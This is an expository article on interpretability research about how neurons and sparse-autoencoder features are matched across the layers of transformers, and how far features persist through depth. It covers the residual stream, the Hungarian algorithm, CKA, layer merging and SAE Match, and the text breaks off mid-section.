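# Matching neurons and features across the layers of a neural network, and how far the same features persist through depth

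## What it means for a feature to be the same at two layers

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, called activations, and computes the next list from it. A large language model goes through a few dozen such steps before it predicts the next word. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the intermediate numbers represent, and most of their tools analyze one layer at a time. If one researcher finds a feature at layer 12 that responds to the names of cities, and another finds a similar feature at layer 13, whether they have found one feature or two depends partly on how the network passes information between layers and partly on how we define "the same".

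### The residual stream

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer has two blocks: an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position on its own. Neither block replaces the vector. Each one adds its output to it:

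$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}$$

The MLP block works on the stream after the attention output has been added. In the Llama and Qwen models that Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, both blocks take as input a normalised copy of the stream, rescaled to a standard size, and add their outputs to the unscaled original. The stream at any layer is therefore the token's initial embedding plus everything the blocks have added since, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

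If a block at layer 3 adds a vector *v* to the residual stream, *v* remains one of the terms in the sum from then on. Later layers don't have to do anything to keep it there, and it disappears from the total only if later blocks add a component in the opposite direction that cancels it. This is the basic reason to expect features to persist in a transformer.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note on the architecture, explains that if a researcher adds *v* to the stream by hand at layer *q*, the stream at a later layer is not just the old stream plus *v*. Every block after *q* gets a different input and, being nonlinear, adds something different. The stream's additive structure therefore makes it easy for features to persist, but how far trained networks rely on it is an empirical question.

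The stream also gets longer with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives a length of about √*L* after *L* layers by assuming that each layer adds an independent random vector of length 1. The cross terms average out, so the expected squared length of the sum is *L*. Over the layers that *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) analysed, the length grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base, but only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the growth in several models as exponential. Because the stream is normalised before each block, a feature's vector reaches later blocks at lower strength even if no layer has changed it. In GPT-2 small, such a vector falls to less than a quarter of its original relative strength by the end of the analysed layers.

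Layers can also erase information from the stream, so it doesn't only accumulate. The same primer cites a small transformer in which several attention heads remove information that a first-layer head had written. Csordás and colleagues looked for erasure by whole layers in Llama 3.1 70B, using the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the stream it is added to. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. If features are perpendicular to each other, a value near 0 means the layer writes something new, a negative value means it erases, and a positive value means it strengthens what is already there. The first layer's value was near 0. The values were then mostly positive for a short stretch and mostly negative for the rest of the first half, before turning sharply positive around the middle. The test used ten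 maths problems, and Csordás and colleagues note that if a layer erases one thing while writing another, this measure will only show the erasing.

Some newer models no longer have a single residual stream. Their design, called hyper-connections, keeps several parallel streams (typically up to four) and mixes them. *GHC* (2026) reports that several recent large language models have adopted a simplified form without the mixing step. According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), most interpretability methods assume one stream and do not extend naturally to models with several.

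### Neurons, features and dictionaries

In this literature, a neuron is usually one hidden unit of an MLP block. The block multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each entry between the two multiplications is a neuron. Neurons are convenient because they are fixed parts of the network, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The residual stream has no comparable units. No operation acts on its coordinates individually, so to a first approximation coordinate 700 is no more meaningful than any other direction in the space.

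A feature, here, is a direction in activation space that stands for one property of the input. Its strength on a given token is how far the activation vector extends along that direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) described this view of features and its main complication, superposition, in which a network can represent more features than its activation space has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. In small trained networks, the feature directions formed regular shapes such as pentagons. Five directions spread evenly over a plane are 72 degrees apart, so neighbours have a cosine of 0.31, and projecting onto one feature's direction also picks up 31% of a neighbour's strength. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this interference. It is tolerable as long as few features are active at once.

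Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. If two perpendicular features in a two-dimensional space each lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features even though the features do not overlap. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector *x* as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, its dictionary:

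$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The encoder (left) turns *x* into a long list of feature activations, most of them zero; σ is a function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The decoder (right) rebuilds *x* from that list. In its basic form, training minimises the squared error between *x* and its reconstruction plus a penalty on the total activation. Each feature has two vectors. Its row of the encoder matrix determines when it fires, and its column of the decoder matrix is what it adds to the reconstruction. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) calls these the detection direction and the representation direction, and the two can differ. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which fitted SAEs to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, found randomly chosen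 SAE features significantly more interpretable on average than randomly chosen MLP neurons.

The matching problem arises because researchers normally train a separate SAE for each layer. Swapping features 12 and 900 in a dictionary, along with their encoder rows, biases and decoder columns, doesn't change what the SAE computes. The training objective is therefore the same for every ordering, and the numbering depends on the random starting point, so feature 12 at layer 5 has no particular relation to feature 12 at layer 6. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, tested this on the SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 model by comparing features with the same number at neighbouring layers, and found large errors in every set of SAE weights.

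### Four criteria of sameness

Deciding which feature at layer 6 corresponds to feature 12 at layer 5 requires a criterion other than their index numbers. Researchers use four criteria, often without stating which one.

Same direction is the most literal one: two features match if their decoder directions have a high cosine similarity. It needs no data, only the SAE weights. It does presuppose that the network uses the same coordinates at both layers, which the additive update makes plausible but doesn't guarantee. (Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so even a modest cosine can be well above chance.)

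One can instead call two features the same if they are active on the same inputs, even if their directions differ. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) contrasts its method, which gives a feature a separate direction at every layer, with earlier work by Yun and colleagues, which required one direction throughout. This test is limited by the data, because two properties that always occur together in the sample will look like one feature.

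A third approach compares descriptions of the features written by people or language models. Balagansky and colleagues had another language model use GPT-4o's descriptions of the Gemma 2 features to label each matched pair SAME, MAYBE or DIFFERENT. This criterion is the closest to what readers of interpretability results care about, but I think it is also the least precise of the four.

A description such as "references to coffee" is too broad to identify a single feature. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) lists five features in a single SAE that all broadly refer to coffee, and a coffee feature from another layer would match any of them by description.

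The last criterion is causal and counts two features as the same if changing them has the same effect on the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) stresses that activation patterns can't establish this, so testing it requires intervening on the features and measuring what changes. Interventions can distinguish features that look identical by every other test. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that fire on only one vocabulary item, which leaves no doubt about the trigger. Deleting such a feature in an early layer disrupted the layers that followed, whereas deleting one in a late layer changed the output directly. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found a related shift in two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the network, the tokens associated with a feature tend to be the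 ones that activate it, while in the last third they tend to be the ones it promotes in the output.

The causal criterion, taken strictly, would rule out most long-range persistence by definition, because a feature at layer 2 has nearly the whole network after it, while a feature at layer 24 may have almost none. It makes more sense to use the criterion to test whether a match matters than to define a match.

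### A feature that turns

A toy network with a three-dimensional stream shows how a feature can meet one of the first two criteria but not the other. The network has no attention or normalisation. At layer 5, the direction (1, 0, 0) stands for "name of a city" and (0, 0, 1) stands for "first word of the sentence". The MLP at layer 5 has one neuron, which takes the first coordinate, *s*, as its input and adds *s* × (−0.4, 0.8, 0) to the stream. The city direction at layer 6 is therefore (0.6, 0.8, 0). A neuron at layer 6 measures the strength along that direction and adds *s* × (−0.6, 0.2, 0), so the city direction becomes (0, 1, 0).

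| Token | City strength *s* | Stream at layer 5 | Stream at layer 6 | Stream at layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (first word) | 2 | (2, 0, 1) | (1.2, 1.6, 1) | (0, 2, 1) |
| Lima | 3 | (3, 0, 0) | (1.8, 2.4, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |
| Chair (first word) | 0 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

An ideal SAE at each layer would contain a city feature with activations 2, 3 and 0 on these tokens. It counts as one feature at all three layers by the same-inputs criterion, because its activations correlate perfectly between layers. The cosine similarity between its directions is 0.6 for layers 5 and 6, 0.8 for layers 6 and 7, and 0 for layers 5 and 7. Someone who compared only the weights at layers 5 and 7 would report that the city feature had disappeared and an unrelated one had appeared.

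The opposite error is also possible. The direction (1, 0, 0) is free at layer 7, so the network could use it for verbs. Comparing weights would then give a perfect match between two features that never fire on the same token.

Something like this seems to happen in real models. Lindsey and colleagues compared feature directions just before an MLP block with the directions of the same features in the block's output, and found a positive but fairly low correlation. They suggest that MLP layers pass on many features unchanged but along a different direction. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) describes the same problem in weather forecasting networks, where it is called "representational drift", and corrects for it with learned translators between depths.

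### What can happen to a feature between layers

Separating the criteria makes it easier to define what can happen to a feature across layers. The table uses "same inputs" as the main test and direction to distinguish the first two outcomes.

| Fate | Inputs | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Carried forward | One later feature fires on the same inputs | Nearly unchanged |
| Drifted | One later feature fires on the same inputs | Clearly changed |
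| Split | Several later features each fire on part of the inputs | Often related to the original |
| Merged | One later feature covers the inputs of several earlier ones | Often a blend of the originals |
| Newly computed | No earlier feature fires on these inputs | No earlier counterpart |
| Lost | No later feature fires on these inputs | No later counterpart |

Real cases can be hard to classify. Lindsey and colleagues describe a feature in an MLP block's output that fires on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and whose strongest inputs are features for the particular words. This could be called a merger of those inputs, or a new computation if the general concept wasn't there before. Apparent splits between two layers are also hard to interpret, because larger dictionaries divide features more finely even at a single layer. One "San Francisco" feature in an SAE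 with a million features became two in an SAE with four million and eleven in one with 34 million. An apparent split may therefore only mean that the second layer's SAE divided the features differently.

According to *fmxcoders*, many features emerge in stages or are produced jointly by several MLPs (cross-layer superposition), rather than passing unchanged from one layer to the next. When a feature is described as "carried forward", the original vector may have persisted, or a later layer may have computed a new copy of it. Comparing directions or activations cannot show which happened.

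### Why the answer matters

Duplicate features make it harder to trace circuits, the chains of features behind a given output. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which two features combine into a third over five layers. Separate dictionaries for each layer produce 13 features, connected by many arrows that mostly mean "this feature causes itself one layer later". Treating the repeats as one feature leaves three features and a simple graph. Lindsey and colleagues warn that this simpler graph probably differs from what the model does.

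Steering, in which researchers add a feature's direction to the stream to change a model's behaviour, depends on the direction criterion. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compared steering directions with their versions at other layers in four models. The absolute cosine similarity was about 0.5 between versions two layers apart and close to the random level between versions eight layers apart. The exception was a direction built from a risk-taking persona, for which the similarity was still 0.4 to 0.5 at 14 to 16 layers apart. Averaging a direction over layers before comparing it with another mixes nearly perpendicular vectors, and it changed the measured similarity between directions by a factor of about eight.

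Whether a probe transfers between layers is a looser test of sameness. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that reads a property off the activations. In the toy network, a probe for the first coordinate, fitted at layer 5, still ranks the three tokens correctly at layer 6 (1.2, 1.8, 0), but at layer 7 it returns zero for all three. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found both outcomes in one model. Probes for the model's preferences from layers 29 to 59 had cosines of at least 0.5 with each other, and in the later part of the network a probe from any layer predicted well at any other. Probes from the early layers were nearly perpendicular to these and transferred poorly. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) found a sharper split in a transformer that solves a digit puzzle. Probes from layers 1 to 3 failed at every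 later layer, while those from layers 4 to 7 were almost perfectly interchangeable. The paper concludes that the representation is absent before layer 4. Failed transfer alone wouldn't show that, since a probe would also fail if the feature were present but had changed direction.

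## Matching individual neurons between layers

Neurons are the easiest units to compare across layers because finding them doesn't require training a dictionary. Researchers pair them by comparing either their activity or their weights.

### Pairing by correlation

The activity method comes from a different problem. Two networks that learn from the same data, starting from different random weights, end up with their neurons in different orders. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, wanted to know whether the neurons were otherwise the same. They trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, ran the same images through all of them, and recorded every neuron's activations. For neuron *i* of one network and neuron *j* of another, they computed the correlation

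$$C_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(a_i - \mu_i)(b_j - \mu_j)\right]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

where *a* and *b* are the activations, and μ and σ are their means and standard deviations over the recorded inputs. Dividing by σ removes differences of scale, so a neuron that always fires ten times as strongly as another still has a correlation of 1 with it. This is the same-inputs criterion applied to neurons.

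The table of correlations doesn't yet say who belongs with whom. Best-partner pairing gives each neuron the one it correlates with most, and several neurons may share a partner. One-to-one pairing looks for the reordering π of the second set that makes the total correlation as large as possible:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i} C_{i,\pi(i)}$$

A small invented example shows the difference.

| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
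|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| a2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| a3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Best-partner pairing assigns b1 to both a1 and a2. If each neuron needs its own partner, pairing a1 with b2 and a2 with b1 gives a total of 2.3. Taking the highest correlation first gives a total of only 1.9, because it pairs a1 with b1 and leaves a2 with b2, whose correlation is 0.3.

Thousands of neurons have far too many possible orderings to try one by one. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in a time that grows with the cube of the number of neurons. It first turns each correlation into a cost, 1 − *C*. It then subtracts the smallest cost in each row from that whole row, and does the same for each column. Every complete pairing uses exactly one entry per row and one per column, so these subtractions lower all the totals equally and can't change which pairing is cheapest. In the example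 they leave:

| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| a2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| a3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

No entry is negative, so no pairing can have a lower total than one made only of zeros. Neuron a2's only zero is at b1 and a3's is at b3, which leaves b2 for a1. When the zeros don't allow a complete pairing, the algorithm keeps shifting amounts between rows and columns, without making any entry negative, until they do.

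The method needs little data. In *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020) got the same alignment between two image classifiers whether they used 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 training examples.

Li and colleagues found that for most neurons, the best partner was also the one-to-one partner. In the first layer, correlations with the best partner ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. Where the two partners differed, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated with the neuron. They suggest that one network might use six neurons for faces where the other uses five, so one-to-one matching leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner.

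### Two layers of one network

Li and colleagues compared only the same layer of different networks. The same calculation works for two layers of one network, but the result has a different interpretation.

The same layer in two training runs has roughly the same function, so we can reasonably expect most neurons to have a counterpart. That expectation is weaker for layers 6 and 7 of one model, which have different functions. The Hungarian algorithm returns a full list of pairs even when some are poor matches, so persistence has to be judged from the correlation of each pair.

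Correlations also arise more easily within one network. Min and Wang (2025) point out in *DOCS* that residual connections make the inputs of different layers correlated, so the layers' outputs can be correlated even if their weights are quite different. Two neurons that both respond to city names may simply be reading the same vector from the residual stream. Their correlation is good evidence that the stream still contains the information, but much weaker evidence that the neurons do the same thing with it.

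### Comparing neurons by their weights

The index numbers of MLP neurons are as arbitrary as those of SAE features, but the neurons' weight vectors all lie in the same space. A neuron's input and output weight vectors each have one entry per coordinate of the residual stream. The neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its input vector, then adds a multiple of its output vector to the stream. Researchers can therefore compare neurons from layers 5 and 20 by the cosine similarity of their weights, without running the model.

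Two neurons in different layers detect the same thing if their input vectors point the same way, and write the same thing if their output vectors do. A high cosine between the earlier neuron's output vector and the later neuron's input vector suggests that the earlier neuron drives the later one, not that the two match.

Many recent models use gated neurons, which have two input vectors and multiply the values read from them. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, note that flipping the signs of such a neuron's linear input vector and its output vector leaves its behaviour unchanged. Two neurons that behave identically can therefore have a cosine similarity of −1 between their linear input vectors and between their output vectors.

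Gerstner and Schütze compared each neuron's linear input vector with its own output vector in 12 models. The median cosine was positive in the early-middle layers of every model and negative at the end, so earlier neurons tend to strengthen a direction they detect and later ones tend to weaken it. Csordás and colleagues found close to the opposite when they studied whole layers of Llama 3.1 70B, where the first half of the layers mostly erased what was already there. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because weight cosines count a neuron that almost never fires as much as one that fires constantly, and they leave out attention.

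To compare two layers, Min and Wang took each neuron's highest absolute cosine with any neuron in the other layer and summarised these values in one score. Neighbouring layers scored highest and the score fell with distance, except that the first and last layers were somewhat similar to each other. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, layers 7 to 12 formed a cluster with scores about twice as high as elsewhere. Even unrelated neurons would score above zero, because the best match among 14,000 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions has an absolute cosine of about 0.06.

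These comparisons assume that the layers use the same coordinates. Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026) tested this in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* by comparing the direction in the residual stream that each weight matrix reads or writes most strongly (its leading singular vector). Between neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the average absolute cosine was 0.80 for the MLP's gate weights, 0.61 for its other input weights and 0.70 for its output weights, compared with about 0.01 expected for unrelated directions.

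Jeong and colleagues also trained small 16-layer networks to find the source of the agreement. The agreement reached 0.96 with both residual connections and the ReLU nonlinearity, but only 0.36 without the residual connections and 0.26 without the nonlinearity. They attribute this to residual connections giving neighbouring layers similar training signals, and to the nonlinearity stopping each layer's coordinates from rotating freely.

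A plain convolutional network has no residual stream, so its layers don't share a common space. The first three layers of the networks that Li and colleagues trained have 96, 256 and 384 channels. A filter's weights refer to the channels of the layer just before it, so a second-layer filter has weights for 96 channels and a third-layer filter has weights for 256 different ones. These weights can't be compared by cosine similarity, so neurons can be matched only by their activity. Skip connections change this. *Residual Alignment* (2024) found that the main directions of different blocks line up in convolutional networks with skip connections, but not when the connections are removed.

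### Merging the MLP blocks of one model

In *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers*, Verma, Murray and Duh (2025) applied correlation matching to layers of the same model. They wanted to shrink transformers by making several neighbouring MLP blocks (also called feed-forward sublayers) share one set of weights.

They ran about 10,000 tokens or image patches through the model and recorded each neuron's value just before the nonlinearity. Using the first block of a group as the anchor, they correlated its neurons with those of every other block in the group, then matched them one-to-one with an algorithm related to the Hungarian algorithm. They reordered the neurons to match the anchor, averaged the blocks' weights, and replaced every block in the group with the average. They tried every possible run of neighbouring blocks, kept the one that scored best on validation data,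 and fine-tuned the merged model for up to 50,000 or 100,000 steps.

The main tests used a 12-layer vision transformer (ViT), the 36-layer language model GPT-2 Large, and a Chinese–English translation model with six encoder and six decoder layers. For comparison, Verma and colleagues also merged the blocks without aligning them first. Merging 13 blocks into one counts as removing 12.

| Model and measure | Blocks removed | Original | Merged, not aligned | Merged, aligned |
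|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, accuracy in % (higher is better) | 4 of 12 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 79.2 |
| | 6 of 12 | 80.3 | 75.3 | 76.3 |
| | 11 of 12 | 80.3 | 39.0 | 58.1 |
| GPT-2 Large, perplexity (lower is better) | 12 of 36 | 16.16 | 17.39 | 17.27 |
| | 18 of 36 | 16.16 | 19.01 | 18.66 |
| | 35 of 36 | 16.16 | 23.02 | 21.31 |
| Translation, BLEU (higher is better) | 4 of 12 | 35.8 | 33.3 | 33.5 |
| | 6 of 12 | 35.8 | 32.8 | 33.2 |
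| | All but one each in encoder and decoder | 35.8 | 29.3 | 30.1 |

In a further test on OLMo-7B, a 32-layer language model, they merged the blocks of layers 9 to 20 and fine-tuned the model to summarise dialogues. Its ROUGE-1 score fell from 53.7 to 51.6. Deleting layers 10 to 16 gave a score of 51.0.

The unaligned version pairs neurons by their arbitrary index numbers, so it is effectively a random-pairing baseline. Alignment beat it in all nine comparisons, which suggests that the correlations reflect some real similarity between neurons. But with a third of the blocks removed, alignment improved accuracy by only 1.4 points, perplexity by 0.12 and BLEU by 0.2. Most of the performance survived even when the averaging combined mismatched neurons, presumably because fine-tuning compensated. The choice of neighbouring blocks to merge also made little difference. Three random choices in GPT-2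 gave perplexities between 17.1 and 18.3, compared with 17.3 for the selected one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that MLP blocks are redundant than that their neurons come in matching pairs.

### Coordinates that stand out at every layer

Unlike MLP neurons, residual stream coordinates share an index across layers. Coordinate 1512 is the same position in the vector at every layer, so the coordinates don't need to be matched. The question is whether each one has the same role at every layer.

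In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) looked for unusual coordinates in the attention weights of 11 pretrained transformers. Attention has three matrices that read from the stream (query, key and value) and one that writes to it (output). For each matrix, they measured the overall size of the weights attached to each coordinate and flagged the coordinates where this size was more than four standard deviations above the average.

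In LLaMA-2-7B, coordinate 1512 stood out in the output matrices of all 32 layers, and coordinate 2533 stood out in all 32 query matrices. LLaMA-1-7B and the older RoBERTa each had a coordinate that stood out in the output matrix of every layer. Only 54 of LLaMA-2-7B's 4,096 coordinates stood out in the same type of matrix in at least three layers.

Dewage and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no controls with shuffled or randomly initialised weights for their related analysis of individual large weights. Chance is still unlikely to explain a coordinate that stands out in all 32 layers, because if the sizes followed a bell curve, only about one coordinate in 30,000 would pass the threshold in any one layer.

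A coordinate can persist across layers without representing the same concept in each. Large output weights at coordinate 1512 mean that attention can write strongly to it, but they don't show which inputs cause this or whether those inputs are the same at layer 3 and layer 30. A feature usually involves many coordinates, so this coordinate can also contribute to many features at once. Showing that a concept persists would require recording the coordinate's activity at each layer and, ideally, intervening on it. Dewage and colleagues ablated large singular values and large individual weights, not these coordinates.

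Activation recordings alone can also mislead. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) correlated each coordinate of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream with itself one step deeper in the network, over 1,000 text samples. The correlations were above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, which they describe as an unexpected continuity. But each block adds only a modest update to the stream, so almost any direction in it should correlate with itself from one step to the next. The high correlations are therefore better evidence of how the stream changes with depth than of anything specific to its coordinates.

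### Whole layers can match when neurons do not

Many studies skip individual neurons and score the similarity of two whole layers. A common choice is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \,\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

*X* and *Y* are the two layers' activation matrices, with one row per input, one column per neuron, and each column's mean subtracted. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. A score of 1 means the two layers arrange the inputs in the same pattern, apart from overall scale.

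CKA is blind to rotation. Suppose layer A has four neurons whose activations are uncorrelated and equally variable, and layer B has the activations *Y* = *XR*, where

$$R = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix preserves all lengths and angles. The top of the CKA fraction becomes ‖*R*ᵀ*X*ᵀ*X*‖², which equals ‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖² because multiplying by *R* doesn't change a matrix's norm. Both terms at the bottom equal ‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ for the same reason, so CKA is 1. But each neuron in B mixes all four neurons in A with weights of equal size. Every correlation between the layers is therefore +0.5 or −0.5, and no neuron in A matches a given neuron in B more strongly than the others do. With 4,096 neurons, the same construction gives correlations of only ±0.016, and CKA is still 1.

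*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) takes an intermediate approach, matching groups of neurons that span the same space and splitting each match into the smallest groups possible. In the rotated example, the smallest match pairs all four neurons on one side with all four on the other.

In an MLP, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so two layers whose neurons differ by a rotation compute different things. The residual stream has no such nonlinearity, so rotating it together with all the weights that read from it and write to it would change very little.

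de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested how special the stream's coordinates are in 12 language models. They paired each coordinate of one model with its best partner in another, choosing partners on one set of sentences and measuring the correlation on a different set, and then repeated this after randomly rotating one of the models. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original coordinates and 0.25 after rotation. The difference had the same sign for all 12 pairs of models, but the best possible rotation did far better than either. The coordinates are therefore slightly more meaningful than random directions, at least between models, and a long way from being the natural units.

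Two layers of a transformer can also have a high CKA score simply because both contain everything that earlier blocks have added to the residual stream. Verma and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the outputs of MLP blocks before they join the stream. They still found groups of layers with high CKA in all three main models, but not among the attention outputs. This may help explain why the MLP blocks merged so well, but it can't show that their neurons match, because CKA stays the same when a layer's activations are rotated.

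### Neurons that respond to several things

Polysemantic neurons are a more basic problem for neuron matching. Suppose a neuron at layer 5 responds to city names and past-tense verbs, and one at layer 9 responds to city names and closing brackets. If the three properties are independent and contribute equally, the correlation between the neurons is only 0.5, even though the model represents cities the same way at both layers. If each neuron responds to ten properties and they share one, the correlation falls to 0.1. One-to-one assignment makes this worse because it matches the layer-5 neuron to a single layer-9 neuron, when different layer-9 neurons may respond to city names and past-tense verbs.

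A low match rate between neurons may mean that the features have changed between layers, or that the same features are spread over different combinations of neurons. This ambiguity is a large part of why researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which try to separate the features mixed together in neurons before matching them.

Some researchers have since gone back to neurons. De Varda and colleagues cite recent work in which circuits traced through MLP neurons were as sparse as those built from SAE features. Most studies of persistence still use SAE features, and researchers must make the same choice between pairing them one-to-one, as Balagansky and colleagues do, and letting several features share a partner, as in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025).

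## Matching sparse features by their weights

SAE Match, a method from Balagansky and colleagues, pairs features one to one. It compares only the weights of the SAEs, so it doesn't require running the model on any text. The method is based on the idea that neighbouring layers may have much the same features under different index numbers. If so, matching them only requires finding the right renumbering.

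### Pairing as an assignment problem

Take two SAEs with *F* features each, one for layer A and one for layer B, with decoder directions $d_i$ and $d'_j$. SAE Match looks for the reordering π that makes the total squared distance between partners as small as possible:

$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{F} \lVert d_i - d'_{\pi(i)} \rVert^2$$

Each term expands to $\lVert d_i \rVert^2 + \lVert d'_{\pi(i)} \rVert^2 - 2\, d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$. Every complete pairing uses each feature exactly once, so the squared lengths add up to the same total whatever π is. Only the dot products depend on the pairing, and minimising the distance is the same as maximising

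$$\sum_{i=1}^{F} d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$$

If all decoder directions have length 1, their dot products are cosine similarities. Matching the features is the assignment problem from the previous section with cosines in place of correlations, and the Hungarian algorithm solves it exactly. The dictionaries in the main experiments have 16,384 features, so each pair of layers has 268 million dot products. The same calculation works for encoder rows, and the main experiments use the encoder and decoder together.

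As with neurons, the pairing rule affects the result. In this invented table of cosines, one feature also has no good partner at all.

| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| a2 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| a3 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Nearest-neighbour matching matches both a1 and a2 to b1 and leaves b2 unused. One-to-one matching must use each feature exactly once, and the best of the six possible pairings is a1 with b2, a2 with b1 and a3 with b3, for a total of 0.85 + 0.88 + 0.25 = 1.98.

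Both methods match a3 to b3 only because no better match is available, so both need a minimum similarity below which a feature is left unmatched.

The cosines in the first two rows fit three different accounts, and they aren't enough on their own to tell which is right. The nearest neighbour of both a1 and a2 in layer B is b1, which suggests that they merged. The nearest neighbour of both b1 and b2 in layer A is a1, which looks like a split, with a2 lost. One-to-one matching pairs a1 and a2 with b1 and b2, which suggests that both features carried forward.

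### Folding in the thresholds

The SAEs for Gemma 2 use the JumpReLU activation function, which gives each feature a learned threshold θ. If the encoder's value *z* is above θ, the feature's activation is *z*; otherwise it is zero. The average threshold and the length of the residual stream both rise with depth, but the decoder directions all have similar lengths. Comparing decoder weights directly therefore ignores how strongly each feature typically fires.

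Balagansky and colleagues move this information into the weights, a step they call folding. For a feature with encoder row *e*, encoder bias *b*, decoder direction *d* and threshold θ, the folded values are

$$e' = \frac{e}{\theta}, \qquad b' = \frac{b}{\theta}, \qquad d' = \theta\, d, \qquad \theta' = 1$$

Folding doesn't change what the SAE computes. Suppose θ is 4 and the encoder's value is 10. The original feature adds 10*d* to the reconstruction. After folding, the encoder's value is 2.5, which is above the new threshold of 1, and the feature adds 2.5 × 4*d*, or 10*d* again. If the original encoder value is 3, the folded value is 0.75, and the feature is off in both versions. The folded decoder vector θ*d* is what the feature adds when it only just fires.

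Folding does change the pairing. If the original decoder directions have length 1, the decoder part of the objective becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{F} \theta_i\, \theta'_{\pi(i)} \cos\left(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)}\right)$$

where θ and θ′ now stand for the original thresholds at layers A and B. Features with high thresholds count for more, and the method prefers to pair them with each other. Suppose a1 and b1 have thresholds of 10, a2 and b2 have thresholds of 1, and the cosines are 0.9 for a1–b2 and a2–b1 but only 0.6 for a1–b1 and a2–b2. Without folding, the method picks the two 0.9 pairs. With folding, those pairs are worth 9 + 9 = 18, while the 0.6 pairs are worth 60 + 0.6 = 60.6, so it picks the worse directions. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether a feature keeps its typical strength from one layer to the next.

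As its first evidence for folding, the paper reports that folded matching has a lower squared error than unfolded matching when both are measured on folded weights. This is close to guaranteed, because folded matching minimises that error by design. Two other results are more informative. After folding, a language model comparing descriptions of the paired features judged more of them similar, and matched features were more likely to be active together.

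### Chains of matches

A pairing of layers 10 and 11 and another of layers 11 and 12 together give a pairing of layers 10 and 12. If feature 12 goes to feature 900, and feature 900 goes to feature 41, the composed pairing sends feature 12 to feature 41. Writing each pairing as a permutation matrix,

$$P^{(A \to C)} \approx P^{(B \to C)} P^{(A \to B)}$$

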